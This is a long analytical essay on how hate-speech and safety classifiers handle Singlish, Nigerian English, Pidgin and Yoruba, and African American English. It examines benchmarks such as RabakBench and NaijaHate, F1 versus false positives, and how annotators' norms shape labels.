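The averages are a poor guide to performance on Singlish. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails had an F1 of 66.5% in Singlish but came last overall because it scored only 0.6% in both Chinese and Tamil. WildGuard scored 78.9% in Singlish and 2.3% in Tamil.

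The systems also did not all have the same task. Gpt-oss-safeguard classifies text according to a written policy, and the researchers gave it RabakBench's own definitions. Qwen3Guard can label a text "controversial" instead of unsafe, and they counted both labels as flags, which helps its score on a benchmark made up mostly of unsafe texts. Perspective API, which closes after this month, had no category they could match to sexual content, self-harm or other misconduct. Misconduct is the largest group in the benchmark, so Perspective's low score is partly due to content it was not designed to detect.

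Chua and colleagues attribute many of the failures to local exaggeration. Singlish speakers may threaten to jump onto the tracks of the MRT, the city's rail network, when they are just frustrated. Most guardrails treated such threats as a serious sign of self-harm, although the paper gives no error rate for these texts. This resembles the error predicted for people who swear at nobody in particular, who also use extreme words only to express a feeling.

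However, the benchmark may penalise a guardrail for correctly classifying a joke as safe. The instructions for the three labelling models list "Fail exams again confirm jump down MRT track" as an example of suicidal thoughts. If RabakBench contains similar exaggerations, the models probably labelled them unsafe. Caution is defensible, because a chatbot cannot hear a student's tone of voice and the student might mean it. But the sensible response would be to ask whether the student is serious or to offer help, and an "unsafe" label does not distinguish the student's message from a threat.

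### What F1 hides

Foo and Khoo's work on GovTech's first classifier shows that a model can get a high F1 score while hardly distinguishing safe texts from unsafe ones. They tested four language models as possible labellers on 200 difficult Singlish texts, 71.5% of them unsafe. Llama 2 labelled nearly every text unsafe, and changing the instructions did not help. Its recall was 1 and its precision 0.73, which gives an F1 of 0.84. The other three models scored clearly higher, and the researchers dropped Llama 2.

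RabakBench has the same problem. Unsafe texts make up 76.6% of it, so a program that flagged everything would have a precision of 0.766, a recall of 1, and an F1 of 2 × 0.766 × 1 / (0.766 + 1), or about 86.7%. That is higher than the average F1 of any of the 13 guardrails.

A high F1 on such a benchmark is therefore a poor measure of false positives. Gpt-oss-safeguard scored 81.7% in Singlish. The first two systems below are hypothetical, and both would get that same score. The last column shows what they would do on a forum where 6% of comments are unsafe.

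| | Unsafe texts caught | Harmless texts flagged | F1 on RabakBench | Flags per 1,000 forum comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful system | 69% | 0% | 81.7% | 41, all correct |
| Indiscriminate system | 90% | 100% | 81.7% | 994, of which 940 are wrong |
| Flag everything | 100% | 100% | 86.7% | 1,000, of which 940 are wrong |

The 6% figure comes from Foo and Khoo's own collection of forum comments. They used controversial threads and offensive words to find comments likely to be unsafe, which made up half the collection, so the share on an ordinary forum may be even lower.

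Low scores are more informative. With an F1 of 37.8% in Singlish, Perspective must have caught between 23% and 30% of the unsafe texts, however many harmless ones it flagged. RabakBench is therefore good evidence that some guardrails miss most of the texts it labels unsafe, but much weaker evidence that guardrails censor harmless Singlish.

On Foo and Khoo's test set, at a threshold of 0.5, the first LionGuard had a precision of 0.63 and a recall of 0.81, while OpenAI's moderation service had 0.74 and 0.56. For every 100 unsafe texts, LionGuard caught 81 and wrongly flagged about 48 harmless ones, while OpenAI's service caught 56 and wrongly flagged about 20. LionGuard has the higher F1, but someone who is rarely abusive and whose messages are often misread might prefer OpenAI's service.

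*SEA-Guard* (2026) reports false positive rates for prompts that annotators in Southeast Asia wrote in the region's languages. On the Singapore prompts, Google's Model Armor had an F1 of 61.6% and wrongly flagged 13.3% of the harmless ones. Microsoft's and OpenAI's services wrongly flagged none, but their F1 scores were only 37.8% and 3.7%. A small version of ShieldGemma scored 10% on F1 and 93% on AUC, which measures performance across all thresholds. Its scores separated harmful prompts from harmless ones quite well, so a lower threshold would probably have raised its F1 a great deal. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which introduced these prompts, also concludes that fixed thresholds give poor results.

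*TWGuard* (2026), which presents another localised guardrail, reports the false positive rate because, in practice, false positives had annoyed users and made the system more costly to maintain.

### LionGuard 2

GovTech's current classifier, LionGuard 2, uses OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large to turn each text into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning. GovTech leaves OpenAI's model unchanged, or "frozen", and trains only a small neural network that takes the embedding as input. The network has a separate output layer, or head, for each of the six harm categories, and another for the overall safe-or-unsafe decision.

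Some categories have two levels of severity. In the hate category, for example, level 1 covers derogatory stereotypes and level 2 covers calls for harm. The head for such a category outputs two probabilities, *p*₁ that the text reaches at least level 1 and *p*₂ that it reaches level 2, with 0 ≤ *p*₂ ≤ *p*₁ ≤ 1. A stereotype might get *p*₁ = 0.8 and *p*₂ = 0.1.

LionGuard 2's trainable part has 0.85 million parameters, compared with 8 billion in Llama Guard 3, and GovTech can retrain it in under two minutes on an ordinary processor. In a pilot test on RabakBench's Singlish texts, this small network scored 85.8%. A version of Llama Guard 3 that the team had fine-tuned on the same Singlish data scored 89.8%, but took 16 hours to train on a specialised chip. However, LionGuard 2 depends on one American company's embeddings. With the next-best embedding model, its Singlish F1 fell from 88.1% to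 64.2%.

By 2025, GovTech had put LionGuard 2 on AI Guardian, a platform for government developers. They can use the classifier to screen users' messages to a chatbot and the chatbot's replies. A mistake can therefore block a citizen's question to a public service, as well as a post on a forum.

On RabakBench's Singlish texts, LionGuard 2 had an F1 score of 88.1%, while the best of the older systems scored 69.6%. (The paper labels its Chinese and Malay columns inconsistently, so those scores are harder to use.) Flagging every text as harmful would score 86.7%, only 1.4 points below LionGuard 2. Another table in the paper gives LionGuard 2's score as 87.1%, which would cut the difference to 0.4 points. With an F1 of 88.1%, LionGuard 2 could be wrongly flagging anywhere from none to 88% of the harmless texts.

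For 10% of the Singlish texts, the overall head flagged the text but none of the category heads flagged it. The builders consider this a safe kind of error, but it would leave a developer unable to tell a user what was wrong with the message.

The comparison with other guardrails has a more serious flaw. Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled both LionGuard 2's training data and RabakBench, using nearly identical instructions. LionGuard 2 therefore learned to predict the judgements of the same three models whose majority vote decided whether it was right. If all three mislabelled a type of Singlish joke, LionGuard 2 could learn the mistake and be marked right for repeating it, while a guardrail that classified the joke correctly would be marked wrong.

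The builders' evidence for local data has the same problem. They compared versions of the classifier with the same design. The version trained only on Singaporean comments had an average F1 of 80.3%, the one trained only on public English datasets had 45.3%, and the one trained on both had 81.5%. The builders conclude that local data mattered most, which fits the earlier finding that English tools miss romanized Hindi slurs.

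The local comments had advantages besides their language, though. They came from the same kinds of forum as many of the test texts, and so shared their topics. The English data may also have been a poor match for the task. The English sets kept in the final training data were a collection of chatbot prompts, posts about suicide and titles from a pornography site, which are not natural sources of everyday insults. A fairer comparison would use English forum comments on similar topics, labelled under the same rules.

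### Whose norms the labels encode

The written rules are Singaporean and differ from those of many platforms. They protect eight traits, including race, religion, age and disability, which GovTech took from the constitution and from national guidelines on fair employment. Sexuality is not on the list, so the labelling models have instructions to treat abuse of gay people as insults rather than hate. The first LionGuard included sexual orientation under hate, so the change was a choice, not a fixed feature of local opinion. The change doesn't affect a score that counts only "safe" and "unsafe", but a service that punished hate more severely than insults would give gay users less protection.

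The rules are stricter than many platforms' in other respects. Swearing about hot weather or a long queue counts as misconduct of the "not socially accepted" kind. When a Singlish speaker vents by swearing in Hokkien, a flag that would otherwise be disputed as a false positive is correct under these rules, because they forbid the word itself. Factual sex education, which the first LionGuard exempted, counts as mild sexual content because it may be a concern for children under 16. These standards may be sensible for a government chatbot that schoolchildren use, but they would be odd for adults on a forum.

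Foo and Khoo combined categories from OpenAI, Jigsaw and Meta with Singapore's official codes for internet content and online safety to create the first version's categories. American companies also built the language models that applied the rules in both versions of LionGuard and in RabakBench. GovTech tried to correct for this by adding a glossary of Singlish and local examples to the instructions. But instructions do not fully control how a model classifies text, and results differed between companies' models. With the same detailed prompt, Llama 2 flagged almost everything, Claude 2 had a precision of 0.97, and GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 both had about 0.83.

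GovTech uses these models mainly because human labelling is slow and expensive, Singlish changes quickly, and a team can revise a prompt more easily than it can retrain a workforce. Foo and Khoo also hired 95 local workers through a Singaporean annotation company and had three of them label each of 11,997 texts. All three agreed on "safe" or "unsafe" for only 52.9% of the texts. Foo and Khoo concluded that people have different ideas of what is unsafe, and that well-instructed models are more accurate and consistent.

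The evidence for consistency is better than the evidence for accuracy. When the workers were unanimous and the models were too, the two groups gave the same answer 94.1% of the time. That figure covers only 3,332 texts, or 28% of those the workers labelled, and many of them were probably obviously harmless. It excludes the texts on which Singaporeans disagreed, where using a label from three language models means adopting one side's view.

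Both versions of LionGuard also learned the overall safe-or-unsafe decision only from texts on which all three labelling models agreed. This removes some bad labels, but probably also many exaggerations and friendly insults, which the classifier will later have to judge.

Human labels would not necessarily have led to fewer harmless Singlish texts being flagged. Foo and Khoo found that the workers tended to mark more texts as unsafe, including generally safe ones. The workers and the six experts had some influence over individual labels but little over what counted as harm, because GovTech had already chosen the categories.

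### Tests with human labels

Two other Singaporean resources rely more on people. SOA, a dataset by Haber, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), contains Reddit comments in Singlish, Malay and Indonesian that human annotators labelled for online attacks. Foo and Khoo report that adapting multilingual models to this kind of text improved their F1 on toxic comments. SOA avoids two of RabakBench's problems, since its comments are real and its labels do not come from the models that trained LionGuard 2. But it is narrower, because an online attack needs a target, while RabakBench also counts untargeted swearing, such as swearing about the heat, as unsafe.

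*SGHateCheck* (Ng, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) instead uses short sentences written to test particular abilities. For example, a model should flag a sentence that uses profanity against gay people, but not a complaint that swears about noisy sirens. Translators produced templates with a gap for a group's name, working from ChatGPT's drafts for many of them. Native speakers then checked a sample of the completed sentences, and the researchers dropped those on which the majority disagreed with the intended label.

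The main advantage of this method is its harmless sentences, which measure false positives on specific kinds of speech. Some quote hate speech to condemn it. Mistral, the best of the five models overall, wrongly flagged 56% of these sentences in Singlish, and SeaLLM, a model for Southeast Asian languages, wrongly flagged 71%. Two other models made fewer such mistakes, mainly because they flagged so little, and one of them, mBERT, caught only 21% of the hateful Singlish sentences.

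This supports the prediction that classifiers misread quotation, but Singlish was only part of the cause. On sentences that condemn hate by referring to it directly, the models' average F1 was poor both in Singlish (0.40) and in a similar English test (0.48).

*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the Singlish sentences. Without special training, OpenAI's o3 reached an F1 of 83.1% and Google's Gemini 79.9%. Across all eight languages and varieties in the study, models still did worst on replies that quote or mention hate to oppose it. Current models may do better than o3, which dates from 2025.

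SGHateCheck also provides the best evidence for LionGuard 2. GovTech reports an F1 of 98.8% on the Singlish sentences, about 78% of which are hateful. If that score includes the harmless sentences, LionGuard 2 wrongly flagged at most about 9% of them, so it was not flagging sentences indiscriminately, a possibility that its RabakBench score does not rule out.

The result does not extend to Singlish as friends use it. SGHateCheck tests isolated sentences with clear answers, and acknowledges that they do not reflect the code-switching common in Singapore. The published accuracies suggest that it has only about nine Singlish examples of harmless profanity, so a classifier could get all of them wrong and still score 98.8%.

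## Nigeria: posts in English, Pidgin and Yoruba, labelled by Nigerians

GovTech's labels may be doubtful because language models supplied them. One remedy is to have local people label the posts, as researchers did for Nigerian posts in the EkoHate, NaijaHate and AfriHate datasets.

Nigeria has more than 500 languages. English is the official language, and people expect it in government, schools and formal business. Hausa is the main language of the north, Yoruba of the south-west (which includes Lagos) and Igbo of the south-east, so using one of them usually reveals a person's region and ethnic group. Nigerian Pidgin, also called Naija, is an English-based creole that has no official status and isn't tied to any one ethnic group. Fewer than 5 million people speak it as a first language, but about 116 million speak it as a second.

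A switch into Pidgin often signals solidarity. Stand-up comedians prefer it because it lets them address the audience as equals, while English would place them above the audience. Someone who answers a politician's formal English in Pidgin may mean to be friendly or to refuse respect. A switch into Yoruba or Hausa narrows the audience to people who know the language, and outsiders may feel shut out.

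English, Pidgin and Yoruba are hard to separate in writing. Pidgin takes most of its words from English and many from Yoruba, including *werey* ("mad person") and *ashawo* ("prostitute"). An English tweet with one of these insults could count as switching into Pidgin, switching into Yoruba, or staying in English with a borrowed word.

### Replies to three candidates

Ilevbare, Alabi and colleagues (2024) collected 3,398 tweets for *EkoHate* from exchanges between the three leading candidates for governor of Lagos State in 2023 and their followers. About 63% of the tweets were in English, 26% were code-switched, 7% were in Pidgin and 3.5% in Yoruba.

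Two computer science students, neither from Lagos nor linked to a political party, labelled each tweet as normal, abusive, hateful or contemptuous. "Contempt" meant strong dislike expressed in a neutral tone, as in "You will still be voted out of office sir." The students' agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.43. They resolved their disagreements in person, and one of the researchers then checked the labels.

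Readers can use the published test set sizes to calculate how the labels varied by language. The F1 columns are macro averages for an English language model that the researchers fine-tuned on EkoHate.

| Test tweets | Number | Abusive | Contempt | Normal or hateful | F1, normal or offensive | F1, all four labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 437 | 35% | 17% | 49% | 94.7% | 68.9% |
| Code-switched | 170 | 52% | 12% | 36% | 95.4% | 64.2% |
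| Pidgin | 49 | 43% | 49% | 8% | 82.3% | 60.4% |
| Yoruba | 26 | 69% | 23% | 8% | 100% | 86.2% |

The model classified code-switched tweets about as well as English ones on the simpler task and somewhat worse on the four-label task. The perfect Yoruba score means little because it covers only 20 tweets, at least 18 of them abusive.

The simpler task is also easier than real moderation, because the researchers removed the contemptuous tweets and counted only abusive or hateful ones as "offensive". When they put the contemptuous tweets back, one of their models classified 36 of the 123 as abusive or hateful, compared with 6 of the 185 normal tweets. Almost half of the Pidgin test tweets were labelled contemptuous. The guidelines' examples of contempt include *Just dey play oooo* (roughly "just keep fooling around"), which a candidate's friend could also have written.

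One possible explanation for the higher share of abuse in code-switched tweets is that people used English to ask about policy and mixed languages to taunt. The writers may also have differed. Rudra and colleagues compared Hindi and English tweets by the same person, but EkoHate has no such comparison. If Lagosians prefer to swear in their first language, as Dewaele's respondents did, that would produce the same pattern. The choice of candidate does not explain the difference, since about 41% of the tweets were abusive for each of the three.

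Part of the gap may come from sorting tweets by language. An English tweet counts as code-switched once the writer adds *olodo*, Yoruba for a stupid person. If many people borrow their insults from Yoruba or Pidgin, the insult puts the tweet in the code-switched group. That group will then contain more abuse even if bilingual people are no ruder when they switch.

The annotators' judgements could matter too, because the line between contempt and abuse depends on tone. Some of their labels are hard to defend. They marked "Your tribunal case is being prepared. Enjoy the office while it lasts" as hateful, although it reads like ordinary opposition to a politician whose victory is in dispute. The model called it contempt, which counted as an error.

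Other errors were real. One tweet told someone to leave Lagos and "return to Anambra", and ended with *omo werey*, a Yoruba insult for a mad person. The model labelled it abusive instead of hateful. It may have recognised the insult, but the hatred is in the English words, and a reader has to know that Anambra is a mostly Igbo state to see it.

### Why precision collapses on ordinary tweets

Replies to politicians are unusually hostile, so EkoHate cannot show how a classifier would perform on everyday posts. *NaijaHate* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024) draws on 2.2 billion tweets by 2.8 million users with a Nigerian profile location. Four annotators, chosen to represent the Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Fulani groups, labelled 35,976 of the tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral, with three annotators per tweet.

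Some of the tweets came from a search for slurs and the names of communities, and 33% of those were hateful. Others were the tweets that classifiers scored highest, and 50% of those were hateful. The researchers also drew 30,000 tweets at random, and 49 of them (0.16%) were hateful.

They measured performance by average precision, which summarises the precision of a classifier's flags across all levels of recall. Random scores would give an average precision about equal to the share of tweets that are hateful. NaijaXLM-T, the team's own model, reached 83.4% on held-out tweets like those it was trained on and 89.3% on the top-scored tweets, but only 33.7% on the random sample.

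Much of this fall is arithmetic. Nigerian users posted about 920,000 tweets a day in 2023, so at a rate of 0.16% about 1,470 were hateful. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that moderators who read the 1% of tweets with the highest scores, or 9,200 a day, would find 60% of the hate. It follows that:

- hateful tweets found = 0.60 × 1,470 ≈ 880;
- other tweets flagged = 9,200 − 880 ≈ 8,320;
- precision = 880 / 9,200 ≈ 9.6%;
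- false positive rate = 8,320 / 918,530 ≈ 0.9%.

Suppose a researcher tests the same classifier on 1,000 tweets, half of them hateful. At the same error rates, it flags 300 of the 500 hateful tweets and 4 or 5 of the others, so its precision is about 98.5%. Precision is higher than before only because hate is over 300 times as common in this test.

In practice, selected tests are harder than this, because their harmless tweets tend to contain slurs or group names. The random sample also has only 49 hateful tweets, 60% of which is about 29. But even a much better classifier would produce mostly false alarms when hate is this rare. To find 76% of the hateful tweets, moderators would have to read 92,000 tweets a day.

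Selecting tweets by keyword also exaggerates the link between hate and code-switching. About 17% of 500 tweets checked from the two training samples mixed English with Pidgin, Yoruba or Hausa, compared with at most 3.5% in the random sample. Of the 84 slurs on the search list, 58 were not English, and searching for Yoruba insults on a mostly English-language site will turn up mixed tweets containing insults. A model trained on such tweets could learn that mixing is a sign of hate. Some of the difference may come from people switching languages when they are angry, but these samples cannot show how much.

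### Training on American and Nigerian posts

Tonneau and colleagues trained the same multilingual model, XLM-T, on four datasets and compared it with systems they did not train. The datasets include HateXplain, which contains American English posts; *HERDPhobia* (Aliyu, Wajiga and colleagues, 2022), which contains Nigerian tweets with the words "Fulani", "cow" or "herdsmen"; and HSCodeMix, which covers Nigerian protests and the 2023 presidential election.

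| Average precision for hate | Top-scored tweets | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-T trained on HateXplain | 51.8% | 0.6% |
| XLM-T trained on HSCodeMix | 63.7% | 1.9% |
| XLM-T trained on HERDPhobia | 68.9% | 3.3% |
| XLM-T trained on NaijaHate | 84.5% | 22.5% |
| GPT-3.5, without training | 60.3% | 3.1% |
| Perspective API | 60.2% | 4.3% |

Half of the top-scored tweets were hateful, so the model trained on American posts barely beat random scores there. It also gave very high hate scores to tweets with the Hausa greeting *ya kike* ("how are you?"), because the second word is spelled like an American slur for Jews. This mistake doesn't require code-switching, but a Hausa speaker who writes mainly in English could trigger it by using the greeting.

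Training on Nigerian data was not enough to make a classifier reliable. Aliyu and colleagues reported a weighted F1 of 99.83% with XLM-T on HERDPhobia's own test set. The same kind of model did poorly on random tweets, partly because it had been trained to detect only hatred of Fulani herders and missed other kinds, such as hatred of women.

A model could match NaijaXLM-T without wide knowledge of Nigerian languages. BERTweet, which was trained on English tweets, did so on the random sample, scoring 34.0% after fine-tuning on NaijaHate. Most Nigerian tweets are in English, so a model can do well overall while classifying Hausa or Yoruba tweets badly.

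The models trained on NaijaHate also had the advantage that the same four people had labelled their training and test tweets under the same rules. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) only partly removed this advantage in a later test, by having three other annotators label 20,000 Nigerian tweets chosen at random from a single day. The best open model, a Nigerian classifier, had an average precision of 30.9%, compared with 8.6% for Perspective. The researchers suggest this lead may be due to shared definitions, since they based the new guidelines partly on those for the Nigerian classifier.

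The classifier has already affected users, though mildly. Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, used NaijaXLM-T to find 73,136 accounts that had posted, reposted or liked at least two hateful tweets about Nigerian ethnic groups. They showed videos by Nigerian celebrities to some of these users, and hate posts fell by 2.5%. Because they assigned users at random, misclassified accounts alone would not create a false effect. But they used the same classifier to count hate posts, and total posting fell by 4.6%, so some of the measured decline may be in harmless posts that it scored as hateful. A platform would need far better evidence about each account before suspending it.

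### Following rules or giving an opinion

A dataset labelled by Nigerians does not necessarily follow Nigerian norms. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive annotation, in which annotators apply written rules and set their own views aside, from descriptive annotation, in which they give their own views and disagreement is part of the result.

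To compare the two, Röttger and colleagues asked three groups of 20 people to label the same 200 tweets. The first group said whether they personally felt a tweet was hateful. The second applied detailed guidelines, and the third had only a short definition of hate speech.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
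| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

People given a short definition agreed with each other no more often than people given none. EkoHate asked its two student annotators to be objective but defined each label in a sentence or two, so its labels probably mix the rules with the students' own opinions.

NaijaHate was firmly prescriptive. All three annotators gave the same label to 90% of the tweets, and Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does, was 0.7. The researchers adapted their rules for hate from earlier studies and Facebook's Community Standards. For ambiguous insults, they told annotators to consider whether Twitter might detect the tweet and ask the user to confirm it before posting. The annotators therefore used their knowledge of Nigerian languages and politics to apply a standard that came largely from American companies.

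The prescriptive method puts norms in writing, so Nigerians can read the NaijaHate guidelines and object, for example, to the rule that criticising a protected group without a well-founded argument is hateful. They could not inspect a few annotators' unwritten standards in the same way. But if the people who write the rules leave out a group, careful annotators will repeat that omission thousands of times.

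Descriptive annotation can record local norms that no company has written down, along with any local prejudice. It also needs far more people, because three Nigerians cannot represent the range of opinion in their country. A majority vote discards the minority views that the method was meant to capture.

### Native speakers in fifteen languages

*AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin et al., 2025) extended local labelling to 15 African languages, including Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Trained native speakers labelled tweets as hateful, abusive or neutral, and a native speaker oversaw quality for each language.

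The measure of agreement was a version of kappa that assumes people guessing at random would use every label equally often. With three labels, they would agree a third of the time, so kappa = (observed agreement − 1/3) / (2/3).

| Language | Kappa | Implied agreement between two annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda, Zulu (highest) | 0.81 | 87% |
| Igbo | 0.80 | 87% |
| Hausa | 0.75 | 83% |
| Yoruba | 0.68 | 79% |
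| Nigerian Pidgin | 0.65 | 77% |
| Somali, Tigrinya (lowest) | 0.46 | 64% |

The data for the different languages are not strictly comparable, because for some, including Hausa, Igbo and Pidgin, annotators first picked out tweets that looked hateful or abusive. Muhammad and colleagues think this step may have raised agreement among annotators for Hausa and Zulu.

AfriHate has no separate category for mixed-language text. Existing language detectors did badly on such text, so the researchers trained a new one and told annotators to reject tweets in the wrong language. Tweets that mixed Yoruba and English could still enter the Yoruba set, but the published scores do not separate them from tweets written only in Yoruba. Readers can therefore learn much more from AfriHate about how well models handle each language than about how they handle switching between languages.

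One example tweet in AfriHate asks in English about the APC, a Nigerian party, then says in Yoruba that everyone there is *oloriburuku*, an insult meaning "ill-fated". AfriHate labels it as political hate. EkoHate's definition of hate also includes political affiliation, but NaijaHate's list of protected characteristics does not, so the tweet would probably be only offensive under NaijaHate's rules. Although Nigerians labelled all three datasets, a classifier that calls this tweet hate could be correct by one dataset's rules and wrong by another's.

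One Ghanaian tweet, which AfriHate labels hateful, begins with "he said" in English and continues in Twi with the claim that all Ewe members of a political party are animals. It is unclear from the tweet alone whether the writer was spreading the insult or reporting someone for it. Code-switched quotations like this are likely to cause false positives, but in this case the gold label itself may be wrong.

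Newer general models have narrowed the gap with local tools. With 20 labelled examples in its prompt, GPT-4o had an F1 of 57% on hateful Pidgin tweets, and a model fine-tuned on Pidgin had 53%. On hateful Yoruba tweets, which were rare in the training data, GPT-4o had 53% and a fine-tuned model had 7%. GPT-4o is now out of date, so a lack of language knowledge is probably a smaller part of the problem than it was, but the disagreement about what counts as hate remains.

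### When the annotators' groups are in conflict

The Hausa word *aboki* means "friend" and is harmless in northern Nigeria, but in the south it can be an insult for northerners. NaijaHate's word list describes it as possibly derogatory when the speaker is not Hausa. A southerner who uses *aboki* in an English sentence may be mocking Hausa people, while a Hausa speaker who does the same is greeting a friend. Annotators from the north and the south could label the same post differently even if they all understand the word.

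Even when native speakers label posts, the targets of abuse may have no say in what gets labelled as abuse. Yoruba speakers labelled the Yoruba tweets in AfriHate, so they judged any attacks on Igbo people in those tweets. They are best placed to recognise an insult and its tone, but they may share the writer's view of what is fair to say.

NaijaHate's mixed team was a better safeguard, but still a weak one. Only three of the four annotators labelled each tweet. If they shared the work evenly, the Igbo annotator had no vote on a quarter of the tweets that attacked Igbo people, and the other two could outvote him on the rest. The annotators disagreed on about 3,600 tweets, more than the roughly 2,200 that ended up labelled "hateful". Many of these disagreements were probably about minor insults, and the overall agreement figure cannot show whether the annotators ever split by ethnicity.

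Some evidence suggests that such divisions are real but modest. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) reports that annotators have a mild tendency to rate hate against their own group as more serious than outsiders do, though not in every group. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of slurs that their targets have reclaimed, argues that comparing insiders with outsiders hides the variety of opinion among insiders. One Yoruba woman's labels therefore cannot be taken to represent the views of all Yoruba people or all Nigerian women.

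Conflict can also affect what people count as hate. NaijaHate gives "IPOBs are animals" as an example of hate against easterners. IPOB is a separatist movement seeking an independent state of Biafra in the south-east. People who see the remark as an attack on Igbo people will accept the label, while those who see IPOB only as a political organisation will call it an ordinary insult. Counting votes cannot resolve this, because they disagree about whom the remark targets.

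Maronikolakis, Wisiorek and colleagues at LMU Munich met a similar problem with Kenyan posts in *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech* (2022). Local fact-checkers in four countries chose the posts and helped to design the labels. The two Kenyan fact-checkers disagreed about whether the Kikuyu and the Kalenjin were ethnic minorities. One said yes, because most other groups were set against them. The other pointed out that they were the two largest groups and held much of the political power. The team added the label "large ethnic group" and reviewed the affected posts.

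That solution worked because both annotators could accept a more exact description of the target. It did not make them agree on how harmful the posts were, and across the four countries the kappa for severity was only 0.23. For a word like *aboki*, a new category would not be enough, since the same tweet can be friendly to one reader and insulting to another. The developers would have to decide whose reading counts, either by having the people whom the abuse targets label the posts, as the Indian project Uli did, or by modelling each annotator's view separately, as in the jury learning method.

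## African American English: how annotators' norms become false positives

The Nigerian datasets cannot show how much of a classifier's error comes from its annotators' standards, because nobody gave similar groups of annotators the same posts with different background information. Researchers in the United States have run this experiment for African American English (AAE), a group of dialects that many Black Americans speak. AAE has its own grammar. *She be working* means that she works regularly, and *She at the library* is complete without *is*.

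Many speakers code-switch, using AAE with friends and family and mainstream American English at work. But the studies below sort whole tweets or whole users by dialect and often leave out those that fall between the two. They show how classifiers treat each variety but provide little evidence about tweets that switch partway through.

### Labels that follow dialect

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two sets of tweets labelled by crowdworkers that many developers had used to train classifiers. Davidson and colleagues published the first, about 25,000 tweets, in 2017. Founta and colleagues published the second, about 100,000 tweets, in 2018.

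Twitter does not record users' race, so Sap and colleagues estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. They used a 2016 model by Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues, who had matched about 60 million tweets to census data for the places they came from. The model estimates the probability that a tweet is in AAE or in "white-aligned" English. The probability of AAE correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the Davidson set and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the Founta set. Removing all the tweets that contained a particular word hardly changed these correlations, whichever word was chosen.

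Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each set and tested it on held-out tweets.

| | AAE | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson set: other tweets wrongly called offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson set: accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Founta set: other tweets wrongly called abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Founta set: accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |

The Davidson classifier was more accurate on AAE, even though it wrongly flagged 46.3% of the AAE tweets that annotators had not called offensive, because such tweets were rare. The classifier got 5.7% of all AAE tweets wrong, so the tweets not called offensive made up at most 5.7 / 46.3, or about 12%, of the AAE tweets. A program that called every AAE tweet offensive would therefore have been at least 88% accurate. Davidson's team had searched for tweets with a list of hate terms, which brought in very little everyday AAE.

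The gap also appeared in tweets collected without such a search. The Davidson classifier gave AAE tweets an average 38.7% probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. In another collection, where users had stated their own race, the averages were 20.0% for African American users and 13.5% for white users. The gap by race is smaller than the gap by dialect, as one would expect if many African Americans write only some of their tweets in AAE.

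In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found similar gaps in classifiers trained on five datasets, including the one Davidson had helped to create. The classifier trained on that dataset labeled 22.2% of tweets from users who mostly wrote AAE as hateful or offensive, compared with 8.4% of tweets from users who mostly wrote white-aligned English.

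They also compared tweets that contained the same word. The classifier flagged over 99% of tweets with the n-word spelled with a final *-a*, whichever group they came from, but this spelling was 15 times as common in the AAE group's tweets. This spelling and "bitch" together appeared in at most 4% of the AAE group's tweets, so they can explain no more than about a quarter of the 13.8-point difference.

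### Telling annotators about the dialect

These correlations could arise because annotators misjudge AAE, or because the AAE tweets in the datasets really are more offensive. To separate the two, Sap and colleagues ran an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They collected five ratings for each of 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with different workers in each:

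- The control group saw only the tweet.
- The dialect group also saw the tweet's estimated dialect, with a note that dialect is closely linked to race.
- The race group saw the author's likely race, inferred from the dialect.

About three-quarters of the workers were white. They rated whether each tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone.

| AAE tweets rated "yes" | Offensive to anyone | Offensive to the annotator |
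|---|---|---|
| Control | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Dialect shown | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race shown | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly lowered ratings of offence to anyone, but only information about race significantly lowered ratings of offence to the annotators themselves. The wording of the question had a larger effect than the added information. In the control group, changing "to you" to "to anyone" raised the share of "yes" answers by 15.6 percentage points.

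It is less clear why the annotators changed their minds. The instructions for both informed groups also explained that the n-word and the suffix *-ass* are usually less toxic, or harmless, when Black speakers use them. In AAE, *his ass* can mean "him", as in *I saw his ass yesterday*. Workers may have responded to this explanation more than to the dialect label. Sap and colleagues add that some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, warns that such information can also strengthen annotators' biases.

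All three explanations support the claim that annotators' norms affect labels, because the tweets stayed the same. But they have different implications for anyone collecting labels. If the lesson changed the labels, developers could include it in their guidelines without guessing anyone's race.

### Could the difference be real?

A sceptic could reply that people use AAE more often for heated or vulgar talk, so a fair annotator would flag more of it. Davidson and colleagues concede that they cannot rule this out, because they had no reliable labels for abuse in the tweets they compared. Sap and colleagues assumed that tweets in different dialects are equally toxic on average.

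Even if every label were correct, a classifier could still wrongly flag more harmless AAE tweets. If the researchers' search methods had made offensive tweets more common in the AAE part of the training set, the classifier could learn to treat the dialect itself as a sign of offensiveness. The gap between false positive rates of 46.3% and 9.0% is therefore strong evidence of unfair treatment, but it does not prove that the annotators were to blame.

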